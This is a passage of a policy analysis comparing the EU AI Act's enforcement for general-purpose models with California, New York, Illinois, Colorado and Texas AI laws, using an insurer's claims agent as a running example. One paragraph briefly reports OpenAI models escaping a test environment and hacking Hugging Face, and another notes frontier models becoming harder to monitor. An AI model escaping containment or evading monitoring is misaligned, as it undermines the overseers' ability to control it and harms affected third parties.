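Developers of general-purpose models have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman pointed out that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By November the Commission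 was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The Commission has apparently not yet fined a GPAI developer or designated a model below the compute threshold. Four months is a short time to do either, but there are also reasons to doubt how much the Commission can do. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Much of the system also relies on developers' own declarations. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers urge the EU to build the capacity to check developers' compute figures and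 evaluation results.

In July, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It was unclear whether the Commission could act, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post.

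The AI Office has opened channels that could help it hear about problems sooner. Vendors can complain if a model developer gives them poor documentation or neglects security. Insurer A isn't a vendor, but anyone can use the separate public complaint form.

### Why the insurer's duties stay the same

Suppose Insurer A can run its motor-claims agent on either of two models, one trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the other with ten times as much. The developer of the larger model has to evaluate it, reduce systemic risks and report incidents. Insurer A has the same duties whichever model it uses, and the choice of model wouldn't affect its duties if it priced health cover either.

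There is a strong economic argument for having the developer evaluate the model. Suppose a proper evaluation costs EUR 20 million and 10,000 European businesses use the model. The developer's evaluation would then cost EUR 2,000 per business. If each business instead did its own for EUR 200,000, the total would be EUR 2 billion, and the results would be worse because none of them could examine the model as closely as its developer can. A company with 45 staff should not be the one testing whether its claims software can help someone build a biological weapon.

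Extra duties for deployers that choose an upper-tier model could also leave customers worse off. Insurer A might choose the smaller model to avoid those duties, and that model might misread more repair estimates.

The argument works well for the Code's four dangers (weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation), which come from the model itself and are much the same whoever uses it, but badly for the mistakes that matter most to Insurer A's customers. A developer whose model passes every test for those dangers may still not know whether it wrongly refuses motor claims in an agent the developer has never seen. The developer also doesn't decide that the agent may pay EUR 5,000 without approval, or that nobody will read its refusals.

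Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface has considered a similar division for ChatGPT, where the EU's Digital Services Act covers risks from how ChatGPT works and how people use it, while the AI Act covers the model. In Uuk's summary, Böswald concludes that a developer's documentation can inform the risk assessment under the Digital Services Act but can't replace it. The same applies to an insurer, although Insurer A may never see the documentation.

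A more capable model can still change what a deployer should do, because companies tend to hand more work to an agent that rarely fails. Insurer A might approve every payment itself while it uses a mediocre agent, then let a better one make payments of up to EUR 5,000 without approval. That change would matter under EIOPA's opinion. A hotel chain that let a similar agent decide on refunds would have no such guidance for its sector, although consumer and data protection law would still apply.

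## How US state frontier laws combine training compute with revenue

The EU puts the same core duties on every developer above its upper compute threshold, regardless of revenue. California, New York and Illinois also start with training compute, but use revenue to decide which developers have the heavier duties.

California's law, SB 53, was the first of the three, and the other two copy most of it. Under the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a company becomes a "frontier developer" by training a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if its revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. This revenue includes that of any company that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that has the same controlling owner.

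A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past the compute threshold. The total includes compute from the original run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material changes the company makes.

### What California requires

SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft.

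| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developers with lower revenue | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses and restrictions | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone could soon die or be badly hurt | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
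| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation, and tell them about this right | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and review it every year | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of the risk assessments for each new frontier model | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from the company's own use of its models | No | Yes |
| Give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company | No | Yes |

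The framework must cover ten subjects, including cybersecurity, internal governance and how the company decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. But the company chooses its own risk thresholds, and the state can fine it for breaking the framework, so it has some reason to promise less. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

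SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but only against large frontier developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue that hid a serious incident would break the law but could not be fined under it. Its safety staff could still sue if the developer punished them for speaking up.

### From training cost to revenue

SB 53 replaced a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024. That bill used the same 10^26 threshold but would also have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sued for damages if they didn't.

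Critics objected that as computing power became cheaper, ordinary companies would eventually pass 10^26 operations. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, legislators responded by adding a second condition, that the training compute cost at least $100 million. If $1 buys 10^18 operations, a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million. If the price halves, the same run costs $50 million and the bill no longer covers it. A developer would then need to use 2 × 10^26 operations to reach the $100 million minimum, so the effective threshold rises automatically as computing gets cheaper.

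Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. As quoted in Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, he asked whether the law should depend on a model's cost and computation or on the system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the compute threshold but imposed much lighter duties and replaced the cost floor with a revenue test.

New York made the same replacement in two steps. The original RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute costs. Its duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for such models. These developers had to put appropriate safeguards in place and could not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

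The original act also covered some smaller models made by distillation, which means using a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million. This would mostly have applied to the smaller models of big developers. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling someone else's model would still have been far below the $100 million in spending that triggered the duties.

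Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, adopted California's revenue test and most of its duties. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

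The amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026) no longer includes the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models or the distillation clause. In exchange, it creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to administer the act. Large developers must file a statement of who owns them and share the office's running costs. The office can also consider further reporting requirements without a new law.

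The revenue test affected start-ups most. The original act would have imposed every duty on a company with $200 million in compute spending and no sales. The amended act imposes only the lighter set on that company, with no fine for ignoring them.

### Illinois and the audit

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law uses California's compute and revenue tests but adds a yearly audit by an outside organisation, which neither of the other states requires.

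The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets conditions for the audit. The auditor needs experience with experts in frontier-model safety and must have no financial interest in the developer. The developer can pay for the audit but can't make the fee depend on the result, and it must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the act's rules and the developer's own internal controls. This check is useful, but a developer could fully comply with a weak framework.

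### The attempt to override the states

In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order did not repeal any state law, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

Congress could override state frontier laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 4 June 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a narrower proposal, the draft Great American AI Act. For three years it would override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. It would leave state laws on AI use and deployment in place, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

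The federal draft has most of the duties in the state laws, and its audit system is stricter than Illinois's. Auditors would need a federal licence and would judge both whether a large developer followed its framework and whether its precautions are adequate. But Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that, unlike the state laws, the draft would require a company to have more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer at all.

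| Law | Normal deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum fine | Outside audit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | $1 million per violation | No | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Every year | Starts 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
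| Great American AI Act | 15 days | $1 million per violation per day | Within a year, then every six months | Draft released June 2026 |

*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says that Democrats' victories in the November 2026 midterms won't end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard. In the meantime, developers that operate nationwide have little to gain from the patchwork. They will have to meet the 72-hour deadline in at least one state, and the framework they publish in California will also be audited in Illinois.

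### The case for regulating the company

Almost three months before California enacted SB 53, Ball and Ramakrishnan published an argument for having the company itself trigger legal obligations. They argued that many of the newest and most serious dangers from frontier AI depend on how a developer behaves as well as on what its models can do.

Some dangers come from a company's conduct rather than from the properties of a model. A company might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal checks meant to prevent this. Danger can also come from a combination of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a skilled agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. A regulator that examined each model separately could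 miss what the two could do together.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that "model" is an unstable legal unit, because developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and connect them to other software. If every small change created a new model, developers would be filing reports all the time. If only large changes counted, the law would have to define "large". SB 53 requires a new report when a company "substantially" modifies a frontier model, but leaves each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides what is substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have each company report at regular intervals on any major new capability it had found in any of its systems, and report big decisions in between, so that nobody would have to decide when a changed model counts as a new one.

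Training compute has similar problems. Developers use existing models to write training material for new ones, and it isn't obvious whether the compute for that should count. It is also unclear how to count failed runs that have to restart, or the compute used by a model that keeps learning after its release. If two states gave different answers, the same model could exceed 10^26 operations in one but not the other.

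They argue that spending is easier to follow. The companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, and legislators can understand a budget without technical training. Their sample trigger covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A company might try to avoid it by dividing $1.8 billion of research between two subsidiaries. But courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and with so few companies at the frontier, the split would be easy to spot.

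This argument is stronger for duties than for triggers. The sample trigger counts only research aimed at models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", so a company could still argue about capability before adding up its costs. A large technology company would also have to separate that research from its other AI work, such as choosing which advertisements to show. Still, accountants regularly divide budgets this way, and a company that spends $10 billion would struggle to argue the figure down to less than $1 billion.

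California's SB 53 partly follows Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal. They thought that a law with a compute trigger and company-wide duties could be a sensible intermediate step, and SB 53's framework does cover governance and security. But they proposed a test based on research spending, which indicates what a company is trying to build. SB 53 instead uses revenue, which measures what the company has sold, and those sales may have nothing to do with AI.

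### When the danger spreads to smaller companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan are most concerned by the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. Suppose a model that can help someone build a biological weapon costs $1 billion to develop today, and the cost falls by two-thirds every year. After three years, a company could develop such a model for about $37 million, less than 4% of the proposed spending trigger.

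Whether a compute threshold would do better depends on why the cost fell. If chips had become cheaper, training the model would still take as many operations, and a threshold of 10^26 would still cover it. Critics of SB 1047 objected that the law would therefore cover more and more companies, but here that would be an advantage. If developers had instead found more efficient methods, a model that once took 2.7 × 10^26 operations might take only 10^25, and the US thresholds would not cover it either.

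Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the largest developers would still need their own rules, because new dangers would probably appear there first. That is reasonable, but it doesn't deal with dangers that have since spread to other companies. They concede that they don't have "any very good answer" to those. A second set of company rules might work if only a few firms behind the frontier were dangerous, but they doubt that this would last. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and might fail without close cooperation between countries. They do support heavy spending to protect critical infrastructure, using frontier models to help defend it.

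California's legislators left the same gap deliberately. They wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged in the act's findings that such companies might one day pose a catastrophic risk and that the state might then need another law. That may be a sensible way to start, but it works only if legislators notice the change in time, and a company outside the law has no duty to tell them about it.

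### The case for keeping compute thresholds

Shortly after Newsom's veto, the AI news publication Transformer defended compute thresholds, arguing that they should only determine which models get closer scrutiny. Developers would test models above the threshold for dangerous capabilities, and any restrictions would depend on the results. The developer of a large but harmless model would have to run some tests but could still release it.

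Without a first filter, regulators would have to require expensive tests of every new model, which start-ups could least afford. Filters such as the number of users can often be measured only after release, when the harm may already have happened. Compute is known earlier because a developer has to plan a big training run in advance. A run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars would also be hard to hide.

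The timing argument works well against the revenue trigger. California's test uses the previous year's revenue, so a start-up that earned $40 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until 2028, when its model might already have millions of users. The argument is weaker against the spending trigger, which includes a company's planned spending for the current year.

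The argument is weakest in assuming that the most capable models are those trained with the most compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main counterexample is OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, which was better at mathematics and coding largely because it spent longer working on each question. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. How well training compute now tracks capability is an empirical question, but a law that counts only training compute will miss any capability a model gains from spending longer on each question.

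Transformer suggested counting reinforcement learning and perhaps the compute used to run a model, or adding a clause for models with similar capabilities, though it admitted that the clause would be "a bit of a fudge". SB 53 counts reinforcement learning but not the compute used to run a model, and it has no clause for models with similar capabilities. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check this.

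Triggers based directly on dangerous behaviour have a different drawback, in that they give developers a reason not to test for it. A developer might not check whether its model deceives people, for example, if finding deception would bring new duties. A compute or spending threshold applies whatever the tests find, so a developer cannot avoid the duties by not testing.

### A start-up and a technology giant

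Two invented companies show how much the choice of test matters. One is a start-up that has raised billions from investors and spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research, but has only $30 million in revenue. Its model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and $300 million to train. The other is a giant with $80 billion in revenue that spends $10 billion a year on AI research. Its strongest model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP and $90 million to train, and it has never trained a larger one.

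| Test | Start-up | Giant |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Covered | Not covered |
| RAISE Act before its amendments | All duties | Not covered |
| California, New York and Illinois now | Lighter duties only | Not covered |
| Great American AI Act draft | Not covered | Not covered |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion test | Covered | Covered |
| EU AI Act's upper tier | Covered | Covered |

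The start-up has to publish its model's release date and intended uses, but not a framework or a summary of its risk assessments. It could pay for a $10 million safety team with less than 1% of its research budget, so the usual argument for sparing small companies, that they can't afford fixed costs, doesn't apply. According to the instructions for the yearly review, California aims to put the heavier duties on "well-resourced" frontier developers, but revenue is a poor measure of a developer's resources when investors provide the money.

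The federal draft would help the start-up even more. Because its revenue is below $50 million, the start-up would have no duties under the draft as a frontier developer. The three state laws that now impose some duties on it would probably not be in force for three years.

The giant has no duties under any of the state laws, because revenue matters only after a company has passed the compute threshold. But adding 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning would bring its total to 1.1 × 10^26, just over the threshold, and all the heavier duties would apply. If it instead used that compute to generate training material with another model, it is unclear whether the compute would count, since the statutes don't cover this case. The giant therefore has a reason to stop just short of the threshold, much like the French firms with 49 employees.

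Most of SB 53's duties apply to a developer's frontier models, so a large company could train one model above 10^26 operations and then release a more dangerous one below that threshold without a transparency report. The whistleblower rules are wider, because they protect safety staff who warn of catastrophic risk from any of a frontier developer's broadly capable models, including those below the threshold.

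Legislators could close most of these gaps by applying the full duties to any company that meets either threshold, 10^26 FLOP or $1 billion in AI research spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention such combinations without choosing one. This would mean more paperwork for rich companies whose models turned out to be harmless, but that seems a minor drawback because few companies have such budgets.

### What this means for Insurer A

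If Insurer A did business in California, New York or Illinois, these laws would give it no duties for its claims agent, because it rents the agent and has not trained a frontier model. The three statutes also use "deploy" differently, to mean a developer making a model available to others.

Fine-tuning would not change this. The statutes count the compute a company has itself used, and even Insurer B would need less than 1% of the threshold to train the agent on ten years of its claims files. Insurer B's premiums are well above the revenue limit, but that limit applies only to frontier developers, so the states treat the two insurers alike.

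A badly drafted sentence in the New York and Illinois acts penalises "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without filing the required statement, and neither act defines that term. The wording might worry a cautious lawyer, but only large frontier developers have to file, so an insurer that uses such a model should be safe from the penalty.

The state laws give Insurer A some information because they make developers publish their reports for everyone, whereas EU law gives it no right to the documentation that a model developer supplies to vendors. If the agent's model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, the insurer can check the intended uses and restrictions before it lets the agent pay claims. From 2028 it will also be able to read the redacted Illinois audit of a large developer. It will learn less about accidents, because incident reports are exempt from public-records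 laws and the states' yearly summaries are anonymised. The insurer may never find out that its own agent's model was involved in an incident.

The published material will also contain little about how well the model handles claims. If the agent wrongly refused 3% of claims at 50 insurers of Insurer A's size, customers would lose EUR 42 million a year, a small fraction of the $1 billion threshold for a single catastrophic incident. A wrongful refusal also isn't one of the listed dangers, unless the agent's conduct amounted to theft.

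The federal draft wouldn't fill this gap. Its frontier requirements won't apply to most companies that use AI in their daily work, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim their approach would fill it either. They exclude narrow systems that process insurance claims, and accept that risk plans and impact assessments might be reasonable for an insurer that lets AI decide health claims. Such duties have to come from insurance law or from state rules on deployers, such as Colorado's, which initially exempted small deployers.

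## Colorado's exemption for small deployers and its removal

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the US, which excused many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from some of its duties. Two years later the state replaced it with a law that has no exemption for small firms. The new law abolished most of the duties that the exemption had covered, so the exemption's removal does not necessarily mean that legislators had changed their minds about sparing small firms.

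### Duties under the 2024 act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to AI that made, or was a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people, including decisions about jobs, loans, housing, healthcare and insurance. To prevent discrimination, it required deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from unlawful differences in treatment on grounds such as race, age or disability. An agent that refused valid claims at random would not have discriminated in this sense.

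Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme. They had to assess each system's impact every year and after any substantial change, check every year that no system was discriminating, and describe their systems on their websites.

A deployer also had to tell people beforehand that AI would help make a decision about them. If the decision went against them, the deployer had to give the main reasons, let them correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. A deployer that discovered discrimination had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general.

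### Who qualified for the exemption

A small deployer could skip the risk programme, the impact assessments, the yearly check and the website statement. It had to meet all of these conditions for as long as it used the system:

- It had fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees.
- It did not use its own data to train the system.
- It used the system for purposes the developer had disclosed.
- The system continued learning from data other than the deployer's own.
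- It gave consumers any impact assessment that the developer had supplied, if this contained much the same information as the deployer's own would have.

The condition on continued learning is badly drafted. Read literally, it disqualifies a system that no longer learns, although legislators presumably wanted to exclude only systems that learn from the deployer's data.

In Colorado, a small deployer would have lost its exemption if it did any training on its own data. This condition makes sense because training can change a system so much that the developer's tests no longer describe it. It was also much stricter than the EU's compute-based rule on fine-tuning, which Insurer A would not come close to triggering.

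The exemption relied partly on documents from the developer, which had to disclose the system's foreseeable uses and, as far as feasible, supply what a deployer needed for an impact assessment. But the act did not require the developer to complete an assessment. If the developer supplied only technical documents, the small deployer had no assessment to pass on and apparently kept its exemption, so nobody would have assessed the system's impact. Even a good assessment by the developer would have included little about the deployer's customers.

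Oddly, a small deployer had to show consumers the developer's assessment if there was one, while a large deployer could keep its own assessment private unless the attorney general asked for it.

None of the conditions concerned how many people the AI affected or what it could do without approval. A lender with 45 employees could have let an AI agent decide 500,000 loan applications a year and remained exempt.

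### From the first act to the second

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 act with reservations and urged legislators to improve it before it took effect, according to Workforce Bulletin. One draft amendment, headed *A Bill for an Act*, would have broadened the exemption for small deployers. Legislators couldn't agree on changes in 2025, so they postponed the act's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

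In October 2025 Polis convened a work group of business, education and consumer representatives, which agreed unanimously on a new framework the following March. Legislators introduced it as a bill on 1 May 2026. The Senate passed it by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 and repeals the old act on the same date. Read literally, it left the old duties in force for the last six months of 2026. However, Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) describes the change as coming weeks before the old act was due to start.

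The new act defines a deployer as anyone doing business in Colorado, regardless of size, who uses a covered system. A covered system is one whose output materially influences an important decision.

| Deployer's duty | 2024 act, ordinary deployer | 2024 act, exempt small deployer | 2026 act, any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Risk-management programme | Yes | No | No |
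| Impact assessments and yearly check | Yes | No | No |
| Website statement about its systems | Yes | No | No |
| Notice before AI influences a decision | Yes | Yes | Yes, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Yes | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Chance to correct wrong data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
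| Report of discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | Yes | No |
| Records kept for three years | For impact assessments | No | Yes, to show compliance |

The National Law Review notes that the law no longer contains a small-business exemption. Most of what small deployers must do from 2027 was already in the 2024 act, and the exemption never excused them from it. The main addition is record-keeping. The new act may also cover more decisions, because Davis Polk notes that a decision need only relate to something like a loan or a job, rather than significantly affect it.

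The act voids contract terms that make a deployer pay for discrimination caused by the developer's own mistakes, unless the deployer used the system in a way the developer never intended and the developer had supplied the required documents. This could help small deployers in particular, since a large developer might otherwise use its bargaining power to impose such terms. Courts must also divide fault for unlawful discrimination between developer and deployer.

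Legislators replaced the 2024 act while it was being challenged in court. The AI developer xAI sued in federal court on 9 April 2026, and the federal government moved to join two weeks later, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). The Justice Department argued that the act violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee because it made companies prevent unintentional differences between groups while allowing some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The new act contains neither provision, which removes much of the reason for the suit.

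### Why the exemption disappeared

There is no clear public explanation for the exemption's removal. The work group met behind closed doors. *Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (Colorado AI Policy Work Group, 2026), its draft bill, already defined deployers without a staff threshold. Small businesses took part in the negotiations, according to the Denver Gazette (2026), so the group is unlikely to have overlooked them.

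Two accounts of the debate focus on other disputes and do not mention the exemption. TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) describes arguments over liability, appeals and definitions. Reed Smith's *SB 26-189 Colorado legislature kicks off CAIA rewrite race* (2026) reports that at the Senate hearing on 5 May, supporters warned that major amendments would undo the compromise, while critics wanted fuller disclosures and a right for individuals to sue.

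The work group most likely dropped the exemption because it had agreed to drop the underlying duties for everyone. The exemption covered three subsections of the 2024 act, and the 2026 act has no equivalent of any of them.

Colorado's removal of its exemption is therefore weak evidence against size exemptions. The exemption had at most six months to operate, and concern that it protected dangerous small firms doesn't seem to be why legislators removed it.

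### Exempting small firms or asking less of everyone

A legislature can spare small firms by exempting them or by cutting the duties for every firm. Colorado did the first in 2024 and the second in 2026.

The 2024 exemption fits the economic case for relief quite well, because it removed duties with high fixed costs and kept those owed to individuals. Suppose, with invented figures, that an impact assessment costs any lender $50,000 and prevents $1 of harm per loan applicant. Exempting a lender with 8,000 applicants saves a net $42,000, but at a lender with 800,000 applicants the assessment prevents $750,000 more in harm than it costs. The 2024 act exempted only the small lender, while the 2026 act exempts both, so the large lender's customers lose the protection.

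That loss is real only if the assessments prevent harm. Companies can treat them as paperwork, and under the 2024 act the public would rarely have seen them. But nobody knows how well Colorado's assessments would have worked, because legislators abolished them before there was much chance to find out.

The duties that remain are easier to defend for firms of every size, because much of the work they require scales with the number of decisions. If the small lender refuses 800 applicants a year, one in ten asks for a human review, and each review takes two hours, the reviews take 160 hours a year. A lender 100 times larger would need 16,000 hours, but it would have 100 times as many employees to share the work. An exemption based on size would mainly deny a review to people who happened to apply to a small lender.

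Dropping the exemption also means that a firm can't avoid AI duties by staying below 50 employees, and that applicants don't need to know how many people a lender employs to know their rights.

Notices and reviews are poor substitutes for an impact assessment. A rejected applicant sees only their own refusal and can't tell whether the system rejects older people more often than younger ones. The deployer could find out by comparing thousands of decisions, but the new act doesn't require it to. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but it mostly helps people who already suspect discrimination.

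Customers of large firms lost the most, because the programme and the assessments went as well as the duty of reasonable care. A better compromise might have kept a yearly check for discrimination at any firm whose AI decides more than, for example, 50,000 cases a year. That would have covered the 45-person lender with 500,000 applications and spared a 4,500-person company that used AI for only a few decisions.

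Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) reports that Colorado's choice is part of a wider move by states away from compulsory bias audits and towards disclosure.

### How size returned in the draft rules

The new act requires human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". According to TSS Colorado, some companies and educational institutions had warned that the 2024 act's appeals would take up most of their staff's time. The attorney general's draft rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), list seven factors for deciding what is reasonable, including the deployer's size and capacity, how much harm the decision does, whether it can be reversed, and what the review would cost.

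No factor is decisive, and the deployer must prove its case with specific evidence. If a decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic need such as housing, the draft presumes that review is reasonable unless it would be impossible or could not change the result. A small landlord would therefore find it hard to avoid reviewing a refusal to renew a lease, but a small shop might be able to do less for someone it refused a store card.

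This uses size better than a staff threshold does, because a firm's resources count for less as the harm increases. But it is less predictable, because a company with 45 employees may not know whether it must review a particular decision until the attorney general disagrees with the company's judgment.

Another of the seven factors, the availability of qualified reviewers, could have a perverse effect. The draft forbids using automated decision-making technology to help with the review, so a company that replaced its experienced staff with an agent might argue that it has nobody qualified to check the agent's decisions. The attorney general should not accept that excuse from a company that created the shortage.

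The new act requires only a description of the decision and the AI's role in it, but the draft also requires the main reasons for the decision. A deployer that can't accurately explain how the system influenced the decision breaks the rule. That influence is easier to explain for an old scoring formula than for an agent that has read 40 documents, so the draft may be harder for deployers of complex systems to comply with, even though it contains no test of capability.

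Small deployers will depend on their vendors for much of that explanation. Under the draft, a vendor that builds on someone else's system must obtain the original developer's documentation, where reasonably possible, and pass it on. That would help an insurer or lender that has no right to such documents under EU law. But the developer of a general-purpose model may have nothing to pass on, because the act requires documents only for systems sold, marketed or set up for important decisions.

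The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page, the public could comment on the draft until at least 26 October 2026, so the factors may change.

### Texas and California

Texas went through a similar change faster. HB 1709, the bill with broad duties for deployers, excluded every small business as defined by the US Small Business Administration. The agency's size limit varies by industry, and for property and casualty insurers it was 1,500 employees when legislators filed the bill. An insurer 30 times the size of Insurer A could therefore have been exempt without meeting any of Colorado's conditions on training data or intended use.

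HB 1709 did not pass. In 2025 Texas enacted a narrower law, HB 149, which mainly bans certain intentional misuses of AI and has no general exemption for small businesses. Like Colorado, Texas dropped the exemption along with the broad duties.

California's rules on automated decisions, which deployers must follow from January 2027, are part of its privacy law and use that law's definition of a business. A company is covered if it has more than about $26.6 million in yearly revenue, if it buys, sells or shares the personal data of at least 100,000 people or households, or if it earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing such data. The second test can cover a company with few employees and little revenue, but it is an imperfect measure of how many people an AI system affects, because a lender can decide 500,000 applications without selling anyone's data.

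California's rules also depend on delegated authority, because they apply when technology makes an important decision without meaningful human involvement. They would therefore distinguish an agent that decides alone from a score that an employee properly considers. But insurance is not on the final list of important decisions, so the rules would not cover Insurer A's use of either system for motor claims. Colorado's act is wider in another respect, since it covers several kinds of data that California's rules exempt, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026).

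### Separate rules for insurers

Both Colorado acts include insurance in their lists of important decisions, but they largely leave the regulation of insurers to insurance law. The 2024 act treated an insurer as fully compliant if it was subject to Colorado's 2021 law on insurers' use of outside data and algorithms. The 2026 act does the same for "the practice of insurance", but not for an insurer's decisions as an employer.

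The 2021 law forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly through external consumer data or algorithms that use it. External consumer data is information, such as credit scores, shopping habits or social media activity, that supplements the usual facts about a customer. Colorado's insurance commissioner applied detailed governance rules to life insurers in 2023, then extended them to private motor and health insurers in October 2025. Insurers must have board oversight, keep an inventory of their models, test for unfair discrimination and supervise their vendors. The rules have no staff threshold, but they depend heavily on where the data comes from.

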